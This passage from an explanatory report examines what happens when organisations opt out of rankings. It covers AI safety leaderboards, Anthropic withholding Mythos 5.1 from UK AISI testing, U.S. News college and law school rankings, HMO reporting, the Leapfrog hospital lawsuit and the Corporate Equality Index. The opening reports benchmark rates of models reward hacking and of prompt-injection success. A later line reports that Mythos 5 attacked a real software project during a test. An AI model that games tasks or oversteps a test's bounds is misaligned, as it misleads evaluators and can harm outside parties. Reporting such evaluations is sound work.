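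Gray Swan's results also vary by test. On reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task, OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places. The best model cheated less than 1% of the time, while xAI's Grok 4.7 did so 50.9% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. A different Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, was the best at resisting prompt injection, with attackers succeeding 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts. A company's reputation for safety can therefore depend on which model and which fault the ranker chooses.

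Newer models don't always score higher. EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* gives DeepSeek V3.2 a score of 73 and the later V4 Pro 70, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scores 73 and the newer Gemini 3 Flash 67. The index is based partly on requirements in European law, so it measures more than refusals. Gaps this small may not matter much to a user.

A weak link between safety and capability can also come from a safety test that is too easy. Princeton HAL's *Safety on GAIA* ranks AI agents on how often they break safety rules while working on general tasks. The first nine all have the maximum overall safety score of 1.00, although their accuracy on the tasks ranges from 20% to 75%. A harder safety test might have separated them, so these results don't show that safety is independent of capability.

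### Mythos 5.1 and the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) depends on voluntary agreements with developers to test models before release. This arrangement seemed to work well with Anthropic until September 2026. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister telling the House of Lords on 16 June that AISI had been one of only a few organisations with early access to the company's Mythos and Fable models.

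On 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 with relaxed safeguards to approved partners only. The following week, the *Financial Times* reported that the company had not given AISI the model to test before release. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says this was the first time AISI had been left out of such tests of an Anthropic model. The *Financial Times* also reported that comparable American organisations had received access, but TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* (2026) had not independently verified this.

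AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed the lack of access in a letter to a parliamentary committee. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes him as writing that Anthropic had made clear at the time that no organisation outside the United States had the model. He added that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. Politico cited two unnamed sources, a senior US official and a person familiar with the matter. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* says the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. reporter.gr's Greek-language report *ΗΠΑ* says a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

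| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| AISI did not have Mythos 5.1 before release | AISI's letter |
| The White House asked to test new models first | Unnamed American and British sources |
| That request led Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1 | Press reports, without a named official |
| AISI is testing the latest models again | The UK's AI minister, on the record |

The third claim is plausible but unproven. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*, which draws on the *Telegraph*, presents Washington's request as the cause. The US official told Politico that reviewing American models first had been the policy for "every new frontier model". That would cover both Mythos 5.1 and Astra, yet AISI did test Astra before release. That test is consistent with the policy if US agencies had already finished reviewing Astra.

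Reports also differ on whether Anthropic gave AISI an explanation. NDTV Profit's syndicated story *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* cites an earlier Bloomberg report that AISI had received none. The letter shows only that Anthropic told AISI who had access, so both accounts could be right if Anthropic never said why.

### How free was Anthropic to agree?

Even if the White House only made a request, Anthropic had good reason to take it seriously. On 12 June the US government had barred foreign nationals, including foreign employees of American companies, from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic suspended both models for all users the next day. The government lifted the restrictions less than three weeks later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). After that experience, Anthropic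 might well have preferred to disappoint a British tester than to refuse the White House.

Anthropic may still have had its own reasons. It could have publicly given AISI an explanation, and it didn't respond to ITPro's questions. But a missing test result is weaker evidence that a company has something to hide when a government may have forbidden or discouraged the test. The unraveling argument assumes that the company chooses whether to disclose, which may not be true here.

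OpenAI's position is even less clear. On 22 September it released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the same day Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reports that neither company replied when asked to confirm that it had withheld the models. Even if the White House made its request as described, one or both companies may not have complied with it for every model.

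### Access since October

On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, announced in a speech that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He said in the speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), that AISI had over a hundred technical experts. According to the Tribune, he also described weeks of work with the US government and the laboratories to "retain access" to models before release.

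The press presented this as a reversal by Washington, but The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* points out that ministers had never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely. Narayan didn't list all the models AISI was testing, so it is unclear from his announcement whether AISI has since received Mythos 5.1. He was confident about access to the latest generation of models but cautious about how long the arrangement would last, because Britain relies on other countries' technology.

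Anthropic and AISI continued to work together. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that on 23 October they published findings on a July test in which Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project. AISI could therefore still publish unflattering results about Anthropic's models while working with the company.

At the end of November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation (10 Downing Street, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). Britain was still relying on persuasion rather than compulsory audits.

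### What refusing cost

Anthropic's refusal brought it some bad publicity. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report of concern in Whitehall, attributed to unnamed people. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) describes British fears that only Washington would review the most advanced models. These reports contain no evidence that Anthropic lost a customer, but British organisations couldn't use Mythos 5.1 at launch, so they had little chance to react by buying something else.

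Anthropic also avoided a low score, because AISI doesn't give absent models a zero. A model on public sale wouldn't have that protection under the Safety Index. A company that skips an official AILuminate test loses the chance to advertise a good grade, which matters only if buyers ask for one.

AISI lost more. It could test Claude Opus 5.5 as a customer after launch, though too late to influence the release. It could not do the same with Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic controlled who could use that model. Developers can therefore most easily keep outside testers away from the models they consider too dangerous for general release.

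## Universities and law schools that left their rankings

AI rankings are too new to show what happens to an organisation that stays out of them for decades, but the magazine U.S. News & World Report has ranked American colleges since 1983 and law schools since the late 1980s. Some schools have stopped cooperating, and the magazine has usually kept ranking them.

### How law schools adapted to the formula

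For *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder interviewed administrators and professors at American law schools. They studied reactivity, the tendency of people to change their behaviour because they are being measured. The schools had changed their spending, admissions and reporting to suit the U.S. News ranking formula. For example, they gave more scholarships to applicants with high test scores and steered some weaker applicants into part-time programmes, whose students' scores did not count at the time. Careers staff spent hours tracking down graduates because the formula included the employment rate.

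Colin Diver saw the same pressure in his ten years as dean of the University of Pennsylvania's law school. Diver (2005) recalls that other schools' brochures began to fill his mailbox about a month before the magazine's annual reputation survey. He also cites press reports that some schools hired their own unemployed graduates for short research jobs, which raised the schools' employment rates. One school reportedly valued its legal databases at the price a law firm would pay, 80 times what the school paid. If a school with 500 students paid $50,000, that valuation would raise its apparent spending on databases from $100 to $8,000 per student, with no change in what students received.

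Espeland and Sauder describe two mechanisms behind such changes, one of which is the self-fulfilling prophecy. Suppose a school falls ten places because of tiny differences in score. Strong applicants then choose its competitors, the next class has lower test scores, and the school now deserves its lower rank. Sauder and Lancaster, in *Do Rankings Matter*, found signs of this in admissions data from 1996 to 2003. A school's rank affected both where students applied and whom the school admitted, and at some schools the change in intake affected later ranks.

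The other mechanism is commensuration, which means measuring different qualities on a single scale. A ranking scores a school that trains public defenders and one that trains corporate lawyers with the same formula, and readers lose sight of anything the formula leaves out. Unusual schools therefore have the most reason to object.

The interviews may overstate the pressure, since a dean can blame the ranking for an unpopular decision. But the admissions data support the interviewees' claim that applicants respond to rank. A school that leaves can expect to lose some applicants if the magazine lowers its rank.

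### Reed College leaves on its own

In 1995 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that many colleges were manipulating or inventing the figures they sent to U.S. News. Reed, a small liberal arts college in Oregon, then stopped filling in the magazine's survey, and its president, Steven Koblik, asked the editors to leave Reed off the list. According to Diver, who became Reed's president in 2002, the editors instead gave Reed the lowest possible value for every missing figure. Reed fell from the second quarter of the list to the bottom quarter in one year.

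After an outcry, the magazine said it would rank Reed using published sources. The college then usually placed near the middle of the second quarter, with a footnote saying it had refused to fill in the survey. But much of the information used in the formula was unpublished, so Diver could only guess how the editors had reached their figures.

Other colleges had trouble over missing figures. Sarah Lawrence College didn't collect applicants' scores on the SAT, a standard admissions test, so it had no average to report. In a 2007 essay on Reed College's website, Diver says that U.S. News made one up, one standard deviation below the scores of comparable colleges. If those scores follow a normal distribution, that figure put Sarah Lawrence below about 84% of its peers. After Hampshire College stopped using the test in admissions, U.S. News removed it from the rankings altogether, Meredith Twombly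 of Hampshire told The EvoLLLution, a higher education site.

It is unclear whether U.S. News had a general rule for colleges that didn't respond. In *Reed and the Rankings Game*, Lydgate (2018) reports that Robert Morse, the magazine's head of data research, said in a 2014 talk that it set certain missing figures one standard deviation below the mean. But in *Students Find Glaring Discrepancy in US News Rankings*, Lydgate (2019) reports that Morse claimed in the same talk that the magazine just used public databases. Both accounts could be right if the penalty applied only where no public figure existed. Both also come from Reed, which has an interest in showing that U.S. News punished it.

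### The students who rebuilt the ranking

Three Reed students, Bailee Cruger, Huaying Qiu and Wenxin Du, tried to measure the penalty in 2019. For *A True Lie about Reed College*, they took figures on spending, graduation and test scores from a federal database to which colleges must report, and added some of U.S. News' own figures, such as reputation scores. They then trained statistical models to predict the magazine's overall scores from these figures, and tested the models on colleges they had held back.

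| Reed College | 2009 ranking | 2019 ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Published score | 65 | 60 |
| Predicted score | 72 | 77 |
| 95% prediction interval | 66–77 | 71–82 |
| Published rank | 54th of 124 | 90th of 173 |
| Rank implied by the predicted score | 37th | 36th |

In both 2009 and 2019, Reed was the only test college whose published score fell outside its prediction interval. The 2009 result is weak evidence, because Reed missed its interval by only one point and about one of the 25 test colleges should fall outside by chance. The 2019 result is much harder to explain by chance, because Reed's score was 11 points below its interval and the other 31 colleges were all inside theirs.

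The students traced much of the 2019 gap to one category, financial resources. U.S. News ranked Reed 169th in that category, although Reed spent $54,567 per student. Earlham College spent $47,956 and ranked 50th. By the students' calculation, Reed should have been 30th. The magazine had also left blank the share of Reed's new students who had finished in the top tenth of their high school class, although Reed published that figure.

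The students' model lacks the share of professors with doctorates and the local cost of living, both of which U.S. News used, and the students dropped 12 colleges from the 2019 data because figures were missing. Reputation had the largest weight in the model, but their only source for it was the magazine's own survey of college leaders. If years of low ranks had damaged Reed's reputation, the model would count that damage as a valid reason for a low rank and underestimate how much leaving had hurt Reed overall.

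Lydgate blames Reed's refusal for the whole gap and gives the predicted rank as 38th instead of the paper's 36th. The students more cautiously concluded that Reed's data had probably been altered, but they found no systematic penalty for colleges that didn't report. Their evidence against a systematic penalty is weak. In 2009 they had one other known non-reporter, Berea College, whose score was about what the model predicted. The 2019 data didn't identify non-reporters, so the students assumed that Reed was the only one. Yet 8% of all the institutions U.S. News ranked had not returned the survey. If liberal arts colleges were typical, that would mean about 14 of the 173.

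St. John's College in Maryland provides a more direct test because, after joining the refusers, it returned the survey in 2014 and rose from 123rd to 56th. Reed College's *College Rankings Don't Add Up* points out that St. John's had not hired many new professors or recruited students with much higher test scores. A college can't improve by 67 places in a year, so most of the rise must have come from the new data. This doesn't prove that the magazine had set out to punish St. John's, because poor estimates of the missing figures would have had the same effect.

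Reed's refusal to fill in the survey is also the most likely reason its spending figure was wrong, since colleges that fill it in supply their own figures. According to Reed College's *The Ominous Cracks in the US News College Ranking System*, U.S. News called the students' analysis "inaccurate" but soon moved Reed up to 63rd. The magazine may have corrected the error, though changes in its formula or in other colleges' figures could also explain the rise.

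### Reed's applicants

Reed kept attracting applicants despite its low ranks. Diver wrote in 2005 that applications had risen by 27% in ten years and that entering students' grades and test scores had improved. In his 2007 essay he said that applications had doubled in the previous five years. These are the college's own figures, and they have no comparison group. More Americans were finishing high school in this period, and each student was applying to more colleges. The figures rule out a collapse, but applications might have grown faster if Reed had stayed in the rankings.

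Reed was also unusually well placed to leave. It doesn't routinely show students their grades, it requires a long final thesis, and it appeals to people who may not care much about a magazine's ranking. It still published its statistics and supplied data to guidebooks that described colleges without ranking them overall. Applicants could therefore look up what Reed had withheld from U.S. News, which weakens the unraveling argument that they should assume withheld data is unfavorable.

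Reed's example didn't reassure other college presidents. One told Diver that if his college refused, U.S. News would "just plug in their own data" and drop it ten places. Another said that leaving without other colleges would be "unilateral disarmament". Only 5% of colleges didn't return the survey in 2005, ten years after Reed left. Diver thought other colleges could survive outside the system, but by 2007 he was advising them to leave only if they were prepared to see their rank fall and would leave even if nobody joined them.

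### Yale starts a larger departure

Yale Law School, which had come first in every U.S. News law ranking, withdrew on 16 November 2022, and Harvard followed the same day. Six of the top 14 schools had left within three days (TaxProf Blog, *Updated U.S. News Law School Rankings Boycott Scorecard*), and nine had left by 2 December (Washington Square News, *As other top law schools boycott US News rankings, NYU stays put*, 2022).

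According to 2Civility's *U.S. News & World Report Amends Law School Rankings Amid Boycott*, the schools objected that the formula penalised them when graduates chose public-interest work or further study, and that it encouraged them to give financial aid for high test scores instead of need. Espeland and Sauder had described the financial aid problem 15 years earlier.

Some observers suspected another motive. The Supreme Court was about to rule on whether universities could consider race in admissions, and the theory was that Yale wanted to be free to admit a diverse class without losing its rank for lower test scores. TaxProf Blog (2022) quotes Brian Leiter, a law professor at Chicago, as saying that he didn't know whether this was true but that it was "not implausible". The theory is compatible with Yale's stated reasons, because both involve a formula that penalizes schools for admitting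 students with lower scores. Yale had long ranked first, so it is hard to dismiss its complaint as a response to a bad result.

U.S. News promised the next day to keep ranking all nearly 200 accredited law schools, whether or not they supplied data, Higher Ed Dive reported. This was easier to do for law schools than for Reed because their accreditor, the American Bar Association (ABA), already requires them to publish figures on admissions, employment and the bar exam, which graduates must pass to practise. Jens Ohlin, the dean of Cornell's law school, agreed that the rankings distorted decisions but kept his school in them. He argued in ABA Journal's *Which law schools are now boycotting US News rankings* that U.S. News needed nobody's permission and had plenty of public data.

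Most schools seem to have agreed with Ohlin or waited. In an *ABA Journal* survey in January 2023, 25 of the 110 law schools that replied said they wouldn't submit data and 22 were undecided, according to TaxProf Blog. Hartford Business Journal's *UConn School of Law withdraws from U.S. News annual rankings* cites a Reuters count of 21 public refusals at about the same time. The boycott was concentrated among the top schools. Nine of the 14 leading schools (64%) had left by early December, compared with 23% of the schools that answered the survey in January.

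### What the law schools won

In early January 2023, after talking to more than 100 law schools, U.S. News announced that it would change its formula. It promised to give less weight to reputation surveys and more to graduates' results, according to Yale Daily News' *U.S. News rankings to be modified, Yale Law doubles down on withdrawal*. In the edition published that May, the weight of the survey of legal academics fell from 25% to 12.5%, and that of employment rose from 14% to 33%. The magazine also began to give full credit for graduates in further study and in fellowships paid for by their schools. The lack of full credit for these graduates had been among the main complaints of the schools that left.

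The timing makes it very likely that the boycott caused at least some of these changes. Critics had been asking for similar changes for years. Yale's dean, Heather Gerken, kept the school out anyway and said that watching how U.S. News made its decisions had only strengthened her view.

The schools that left suffered no obvious penalty in the new ranking. Yale kept first place, now tied with Stanford, which had also left. Harvard slipped from fourth to fifth, Columbia from fourth to eighth and Georgetown from 14th to 15th, but Duke, which had also left, rose from 11th to fifth. Cornell, which had stayed, fell from 12th to 13th. Because the formula changed in the same edition, these shifts can't show how leaving alone would have affected a school's rank.

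U.S. News had rebuilt the ranking around public data, so schools that withheld their surveys had less influence over later editions. They avoid the paperwork but still have a reason to improve whatever the formula counts. With more weight on the bar exam, for instance, schools may become more reluctant to admit applicants who look likely to fail it.

Nobody appears to have published a study comparing applications at the schools that left with those at similar schools that stayed. Such a study would be possible, because law schools must report their applications every year. Its absence matters less here than for Reed, because the schools that left hardly changed rank and applicants had little new information to respond to.

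### Why numbers and reputation mattered

Reed and the law schools made much the same complaint, but the law schools got a new formula within two months, partly because many of them left. Few readers notice when a ranker marks down one small college. If the ranker had put Yale, Harvard and Stanford at the bottom of its law ranking, readers would have doubted the ranking instead of the schools. Leaving together therefore protected the law schools from the treatment Reed received.

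Reputation also mattered. In Bloomberg Government's *Law School Boycott of U.S. News Ranking Is a Big Nothing Burger*, Sarah Zearfoss of the University of Michigan's law school said the movement "had to start with Yale" because Yale consistently ranked first. Applicants already know that Yale is a good law school. A lesser-known school may depend on its rank to reach applicants from outside its region, and people are more likely to see its departure as an excuse. ABA Journal's *More top law schools boycott US News rankings* reported within weeks of Yale's announcement that lower-ranked schools were reluctant to leave.

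AI companies differ in the same way. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all stopped answering the AI Safety Index survey, the Future of Life Institute would lose much of its claim to cover the leading developers fairly. Mistral's failure to respond does not have that effect on its own. But the three leaders gain the most from high grades, so they have less reason to leave than the law schools had.

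### Universities that left international rankings

Times Higher Education, a British publisher, ranks universities around the world but includes only those that submit data. A university that refuses is left off the list, so it can't receive a low rank based on guesses. Universities below it move up, and readers who know only that list may not realise it is missing.

| Institution | Announcement | Main reason given |
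|---|---|---|
| Seven Indian Institutes of Technology | 2020 | The method was not transparent |
| Utrecht University | 2023 | Rankings reward competition over cooperation, and one number can't capture a university's quality |
| University of Zurich | 2024 | Rankings encourage quantity over quality in research |
| Sorbonne University | 2025 | The data and methods are not open |

The seven Indian institutes left together after THE's previous edition had placed a much younger institute, at Ropar, above all of them. They believed the result showed a faulty method, and they may have been right, but it was also embarrassing, which gave them another motive to leave. They continued to appear in the ranking by QS, a British competitor of THE, where several of them did better than the rest of India's universities. Their objection was therefore to one ranker's method, and they could leave its ranking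 while remaining visible to foreign students.

Utrecht, Zurich and the Sorbonne left separately. Each was in THE's top 100 before it left, so a bad result is a less convincing explanation for its departure. All three had signed a European agreement on reforming research assessment, which discourages the use of university rankings to judge researchers. Each can therefore present its departure as carrying out a policy that hundreds of institutions support, which gives it some of the cover that the law schools got from one another.

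The effect of leaving on recruitment is unknown, because the European departures are recent and the pandemic disrupted international study soon after the Indian institutes left. Most undergraduates enter the Indian institutes through a national exam that is far harder to pass than most universities' admissions tests, so a missing rank is unlikely to leave places empty. Foreign students and researchers know less about the institutes, so they would be a better group to study.

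## Health plans, hospitals and corporations that stopped reporting

In the late 1990s, American health plans with low scores were far more likely than high scorers to withdraw from public reporting, whereas most of the universities and law schools that left their rankings had done well in them. The plans were health maintenance organisations (HMOs), insurers that generally pay only for care from their own network of doctors. Many sent the National Committee for Quality Assurance (NCQA), a non-profit that accredits health plans, standard figures on the quality of care, such as how many women they screened for breast cancer. A plan could submit its figures for accreditation and still keep them from the public, according to the Commonwealth Fund (2003).

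### Which health plans withdrew

*Relationships Between Low Quality-of-Care Scores and HMO’s Subsequent Public Disclosure* (McCormick et al., 2002) examined which health plans stopped publishing their scores between 1997 and 1999, comparing the highest-scoring third with the lowest. Of the 329 plans that published in the first year, 161 (49%) stopped the next year, according to HealthDay's *Worst HMOs Don't Let Public Know Their Flaws*. The trade magazine Managed Care reported that low scorers were three times as likely to withdraw as higher scorers.

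This is stronger evidence of selective exit than a comparison from a single year. In the AI Safety Index, not responding can itself lower a company's grade. These health plans got their low scores while they were still taking part, so their later withdrawal can't have caused the scores. That doesn't prove the plans left to hide them, since a plan that was losing money might have provided worse care and also had less staff time for reporting.

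An industry can look better without improving if low scorers are more likely to stop reporting. Suppose the 329 plans formed three nearly equal groups scoring 50, 60 and 70, and that 82 plans withdrew from the lowest group, 52 from the middle and 27 from the highest. The average published score would rise from 60 to 63.

Readers could also have missed how many plans had stopped publishing their scores, because the total number publishing fell by only 9% in 1998, to 298. At least 130 newcomers must have replaced most of the plans that left.

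Margaret O'Kane, NCQA's president, called the study's criticism unfounded. She said the pattern had last held in 1998, the year NCQA first reported it. NCQA then required public reporting from 1999, which it could do because plans also wanted its accreditation. An AI ranker that offers only a grade lacks comparable leverage over companies.

### Competition and disclosure

By the end of 1998, fewer than half of the HMOs in operation had applied for NCQA accreditation. If unraveling had worked, nearly every plan would have sought accreditation and published its scores. In a 2005 study of these decisions, the economist Ginger Jin found that plans used disclosure to set themselves apart from competitors, and that they disclosed less in highly competitive markets.

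One explanation is that publishing scores attracts fewer customers when similar competitors have already published theirs. Suppose a health plan would gain 1,000 members if it were the only one in its city to publish, but only 200 if four similar plans had published first. If reporting costs as much as the profit on 300 members, the plan would make money by reporting first but lose money by reporting fifth.

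According to the unraveling argument, the fifth plan has a strong reason to publish, because buyers would otherwise assume it was the worst of the five. Jin's result suggests that many buyers didn't assume this, or that plans didn't expect them to. Having more AI developers on a leaderboard therefore won't necessarily put more pressure on the others to join.

### How Leapfrog scores a missing answer

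Large employers and other buyers of health care founded the Leapfrog Group, a non-profit, in 2000. It grades American hospitals on safety from A to F twice a year. It had no power to make hospitals report, but until 2026 it also graded those that skipped its voluntary survey. A ruling on this method by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2026) describes how Leapfrog filled in the missing answers.

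The grade combines 22 measures. Ten cover harm to patients, such as infections and falls, and 12 cover safety practices, with each group counting for half the grade. Some data come from the federal agency that runs Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, and the rest from the survey. If a hospital doesn't answer, Leapfrog can replace some missing figures with federal data and leave others out. It has no other data for four of the practices: electronic ordering of medicines, barcode checks before staff give them, intensive-care staffing and hand hygiene.

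Until autumn 2024, when a hospital did not answer, Leapfrog first looked for a recent score on these four measures. If it found none, it gave the hospital the average of similar hospitals on three of them, so a hospital that expected to score below average did better by not answering. Leapfrog then switched to a value based on the lowest score any participant had received on each measure.

| | Average participant, spring 2025 | Hospital with no recent answers |
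|---|---|---|
| Total on the four measures | 362 out of 400 | 60 out of 400 |
| Weight of the four measures in the grade | 24% | 31% |

The weight is higher for non-participants because Leapfrog leaves out three other survey measures and redistributes their weight among the remaining measures. If the four measures counted equally in a simple weighted average, giving a hospital these scores instead of the participants' average would lower its score by about 23 points out of 100.

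The old rule treated hospitals that did not report as average, as a naive reader would. The new rule gave them the lowest score on all four measures, much as the buyer in Milgrom's model assumes the worst. The evidence did not fully support this, because no participating hospital had scored that low on all four.

### The hospitals' lawsuit

Five hospitals in Palm Beach County, Florida, all owned by Tenet Healthcare, sued Leapfrog in April 2025 under the state's consumer-protection law. They had stopped answering Leapfrog's survey during the pandemic, when they needed the staff for other work. None had an F in spring 2024, but three received one that autumn, after the change. The hospitals argued that Leapfrog had invented their scores to force them back into the survey. They also argued that Leapfrog's business depended on participation, according to WUSF (2025), a Florida public broadcaster.

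Leapfrog argued that hospitals often skip the survey because they have poor results to hide. It had announced the new rule months ahead and applied it nationwide. Leapfrog says on its website that more than 400 other hospitals skipped the survey in spring 2025 and still earned better grades than these five. At the trial, its expert recalculated the five hospitals' grades without the four disputed measures and found that they were just as poor.

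The hospitals' expert instead gave them average scores for all the missing safety practices and reached a different conclusion. His assumption was generous, since it restored the advantage that had led Leapfrog to change the rule. The judge, Donald Middlebrooks, said the evidence didn't show which expert was right. The five hospitals may well have deserved low grades on other grounds. Stet News' *Tenet's 5-star court victory belies 1-star federal ratings* (2026) contrasts their win with Tenet's poor federal ratings.

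In March 2026 Middlebrooks ruled that Leapfrog's practice was both unfair and deceptive. Leapfrog said on its website that the grade reflected safety, not whether a hospital had completed the survey. It took 23 clicks to find the footnote that explained an assigned score, and only about 3% of visitors to the five hospitals' pages opened the full method. Leapfrog's chief executive, Leah Binder, had written privately that assigning the lowest score would be "a major incentive to report to the survey". The judge concluded that the low scores were a punishment for refusing to complete the survey and did not measure safety.

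He also found no persuasive evidence for Leapfrog's assumption about hospitals that didn't respond. Binder had testified that the survey took two weeks of staff time, so a hospital might decline even if its results were good. Leapfrog could have tested its assumption as McCormick and colleagues did, by checking how hospitals had scored before they stopped taking part. The five Tenet hospitals would have counted against the assumption, because in 2021, the last year they responded, they scored 370 out of 400 on the four disputed measures, slightly above the participants' average in 2025.

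### Patients who went elsewhere

The trial produced unusually direct evidence that a low grade for refusing to report can drive customers away. The chief executive of West Boca Medical Center testified that walk-in emergency patients fell by about 15% from 2024 to 2025, while ambulance patients, who usually don't choose their hospital, fell by 3%. At Delray Medical Center, walk-ins fell by 7–8% while ambulance arrivals rose by about 6%. One West Boca patient with an open fracture left against medical advice after his daughter saw the hospital's grade.

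Ambulance patients are a useful comparison because a grade shouldn't affect where they go. But the figures come from executives of the hospitals that were suing, and the order includes no comparison with hospitals whose grades had stayed the same. Some walk-in patients may have switched to urgent-care clinics for unrelated reasons. Leapfrog had also bought Google advertisements that showed the five hospitals' grades to local people who searched for them, so the grades got more publicity than a ranking normally does.

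### Participation with and without the penalty

Participation in the survey rose from 64% in 2023 to 73% before the 2024 change, and then to 79% after it, according to the District Court. Middlebrooks took this as a sign that the penalty had worked. The penalty probably had some effect, but participation had already risen nine percentage points before the change, compared with six after it. Some of the earlier rise may have come from hospitals that knew the new rule was coming.

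The order applied only to the five hospitals, but Leapfrog chose to stop grading all non-participants, about 450 nationwide, as WUSF's *Florida hospitals surge to seventh nationally in Leapfrog's spring safety grades* (2026) reports. In July 2026 The Leapfrog Group (2026) still published survey results for more than 2,400 hospitals, which it called part of its highest participation ever. Hospitals may have expected the penalty to return if Leapfrog won its appeal, and employers' coalitions were also urging them to take part. Even so, this turnout weakens the case that Leapfrog needed the penalty.

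*Map Shows the Worst States to End up in Hospital* (Castro, 2026) reports that Leapfrog graded 2,366 hospitals in its autumn 2026 edition and listed another 447 as "Grade Not Assigned". Leaving hospitals ungraded protects good ones from an undeserved F, but it also lets bad ones keep a poor result from being published, as low-scoring HMOs could in the 1990s.

### May a ranker mark down silence?

For the five hospitals, the order bars Leapfrog from using assumed values, from weighting the measures differently because a hospital didn't take part, and from lowering a grade because a hospital withheld data. Adding a clear warning label wouldn't be enough to comply. At the trial, Leapfrog's expert dropped the missing measures and gave the others more weight, but the order rules that out too. Leapfrog could presumably grade every hospital on public data alone, much as U.S. News rebuilt its law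 school ranking after the boycott.

Leapfrog has appealed, arguing in its brief that its grades are opinions protected by the First Amendment to the US Constitution and that the hospitals didn't show it had recklessly disregarded the truth (WUSF's *Leapfrog appeals judge's ruling for South Florida hospitals over safety grades* (2026)). According to The Leapfrog Group, an Illinois court cited the First Amendment when it dismissed another hospital's lawsuit in 2018. News organisations have backed Leapfrog, according to Law360's *Media Backs Hospital Ratings Co. in 1st Amendment Dispute*. In July the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit (2026) reset the timetable for the briefs at both sides' request, and Leapfrog filed its first on 10 September.

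In November 2026 Florida's attorney general brought a second case, suing Leapfrog and Binder over the low scores for non-participants (Gay, 2026, *Florida sues hospital rating group over allegedly misleading safety grades*). The state also accuses Leapfrog of falsely telling patients that experts had peer-reviewed its method (Mayer, 2026, *Florida AG sues Leapfrog, says misleading hospital safety grades influenced patients' care*).

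For now, the safest reading is that a ranker takes a legal risk in Florida if it invents a low value, presents it as a measurement and uses it to force participation. A ranker that openly labels a gap can better defend itself against a claim of deception. It may still be accused of unfairness, because Middlebrooks thought that even a score of zero would wrongly suggest poor performance. The AI Safety Index, for example, gives zeros for missing information on whistleblowing, but it publishes the evidence behind them.

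Even a ranker that expects to win may not be able to afford the case. The hospitals asked the court to make Leapfrog pay about $10.5 million in legal costs, which Leapfrog called "a financial death sentence" (Becker's Hospital Review, *Tenet system asks court to make Leapfrog pay $10.5M in legal fees*, 2026). Judge Middlebrooks has put off ruling on the request until the appeals end.

### When taking part becomes the risk

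Hospitals risked a bad grade if they left Leapfrog's survey, whereas companies came to face a political risk if they stayed in the Corporate Equality Index. The Human Rights Campaign (HRC), an American LGBTQ rights organisation, has used the index since 2002 to score companies out of 100 on policies such as protection from discrimination and equal benefits.

In 2024 several companies left while conservative activists were campaigning against corporate diversity programmes. The home-improvement chain Lowe's said it wanted its policies to be lawful and to include everyone, and it also planned to stop sponsoring some festivals and parades. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reported that the drinks companies Brown-Forman and Molson Coors announced their departures as part of wider cuts to their diversity programmes.

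HRC said it would deduct 25 points from any company that publicly withdrew, and would keep ranking every company in the Fortune 500. A company with a perfect score would therefore fall to 75 without changing any of its policies. Unlike Leapfrog, HRC announced its penalty openly, but the penalty was poorly suited to the situation because a company trying to placate HRC's opponents might not mind a low score. The deduction also seems to have applied only to public withdrawals, which gave companies a reason to stop responding without announcing it.

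The departures of 2024 barely affected the total number of participants. The number from the Fortune 500 had levelled off by the 2025 edition, a researcher at the conservative group 1792 Exchange told Fox News (2026). It then fell 65%, from 377 to 131, in the 2026 edition. Between the two editions, in January 2025, President Trump signed an order requiring federal contractors to certify that they ran no illegal diversity programmes.

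HRC noted that many of the companies that left hold federal contracts (Hotspots Magazine, 2026). The timing is consistent with those contracts being a reason to leave, but many Fortune 500 companies hold federal contracts anyway. Comparing how often contractors and other companies left would give better evidence. HRC's foundation also blamed the political and regulatory climate (People of Color in Tech, 2026).

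Opponents of the index think companies had stayed in it until then out of fear. The Heritage Foundation's *The Corporate Equality Scorecard Nobody Asked for Is Finally in Retreat* (2026) compares it to a protection racket, arguing that companies took part to avoid public shaming. HRC would reject that comparison, but both sides attribute companies' choices largely to outside pressure, so taking part doesn't reliably show what a company believes about the policies being scored.

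Total participation stayed at about 1,450, according to Parisi (2026). If HRC counted participants in the same way both years, roughly 250 more companies outside the Fortune 500 must have joined. As with the HMOs, the total did not show that a large and important group had left. Of the 131 Fortune 500 companies that remained, 108 scored 100, so the index did little to distinguish between them.

HRC says companies kept or expanded the policies it measures, with no decline on any criterion. If this comparison covers only companies that still answer the survey, it is weak evidence about those that left. A company that left could also have kept its policies and only stopped publicizing them, in which case its withdrawal would have deprived the public of information without harming employees.

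None of these figures measure whether leaving affected a company's sales, recruitment or share price. That would be hard to establish for the companies that left in 2024, because they announced other changes at the same time. For example, a customer might have stopped shopping at Lowe's because of the parades, without having heard of the index.

### How far these cases apply to AI scorecards

| | Health plans, 1997–98 | Hospitals, 2024–25 | Corporate Equality Index |
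|---|---|---|---|
| Could the organisation refuse to report? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Did the ranker still publish a rating? | No | Yes | Yes, for Fortune 500 companies |
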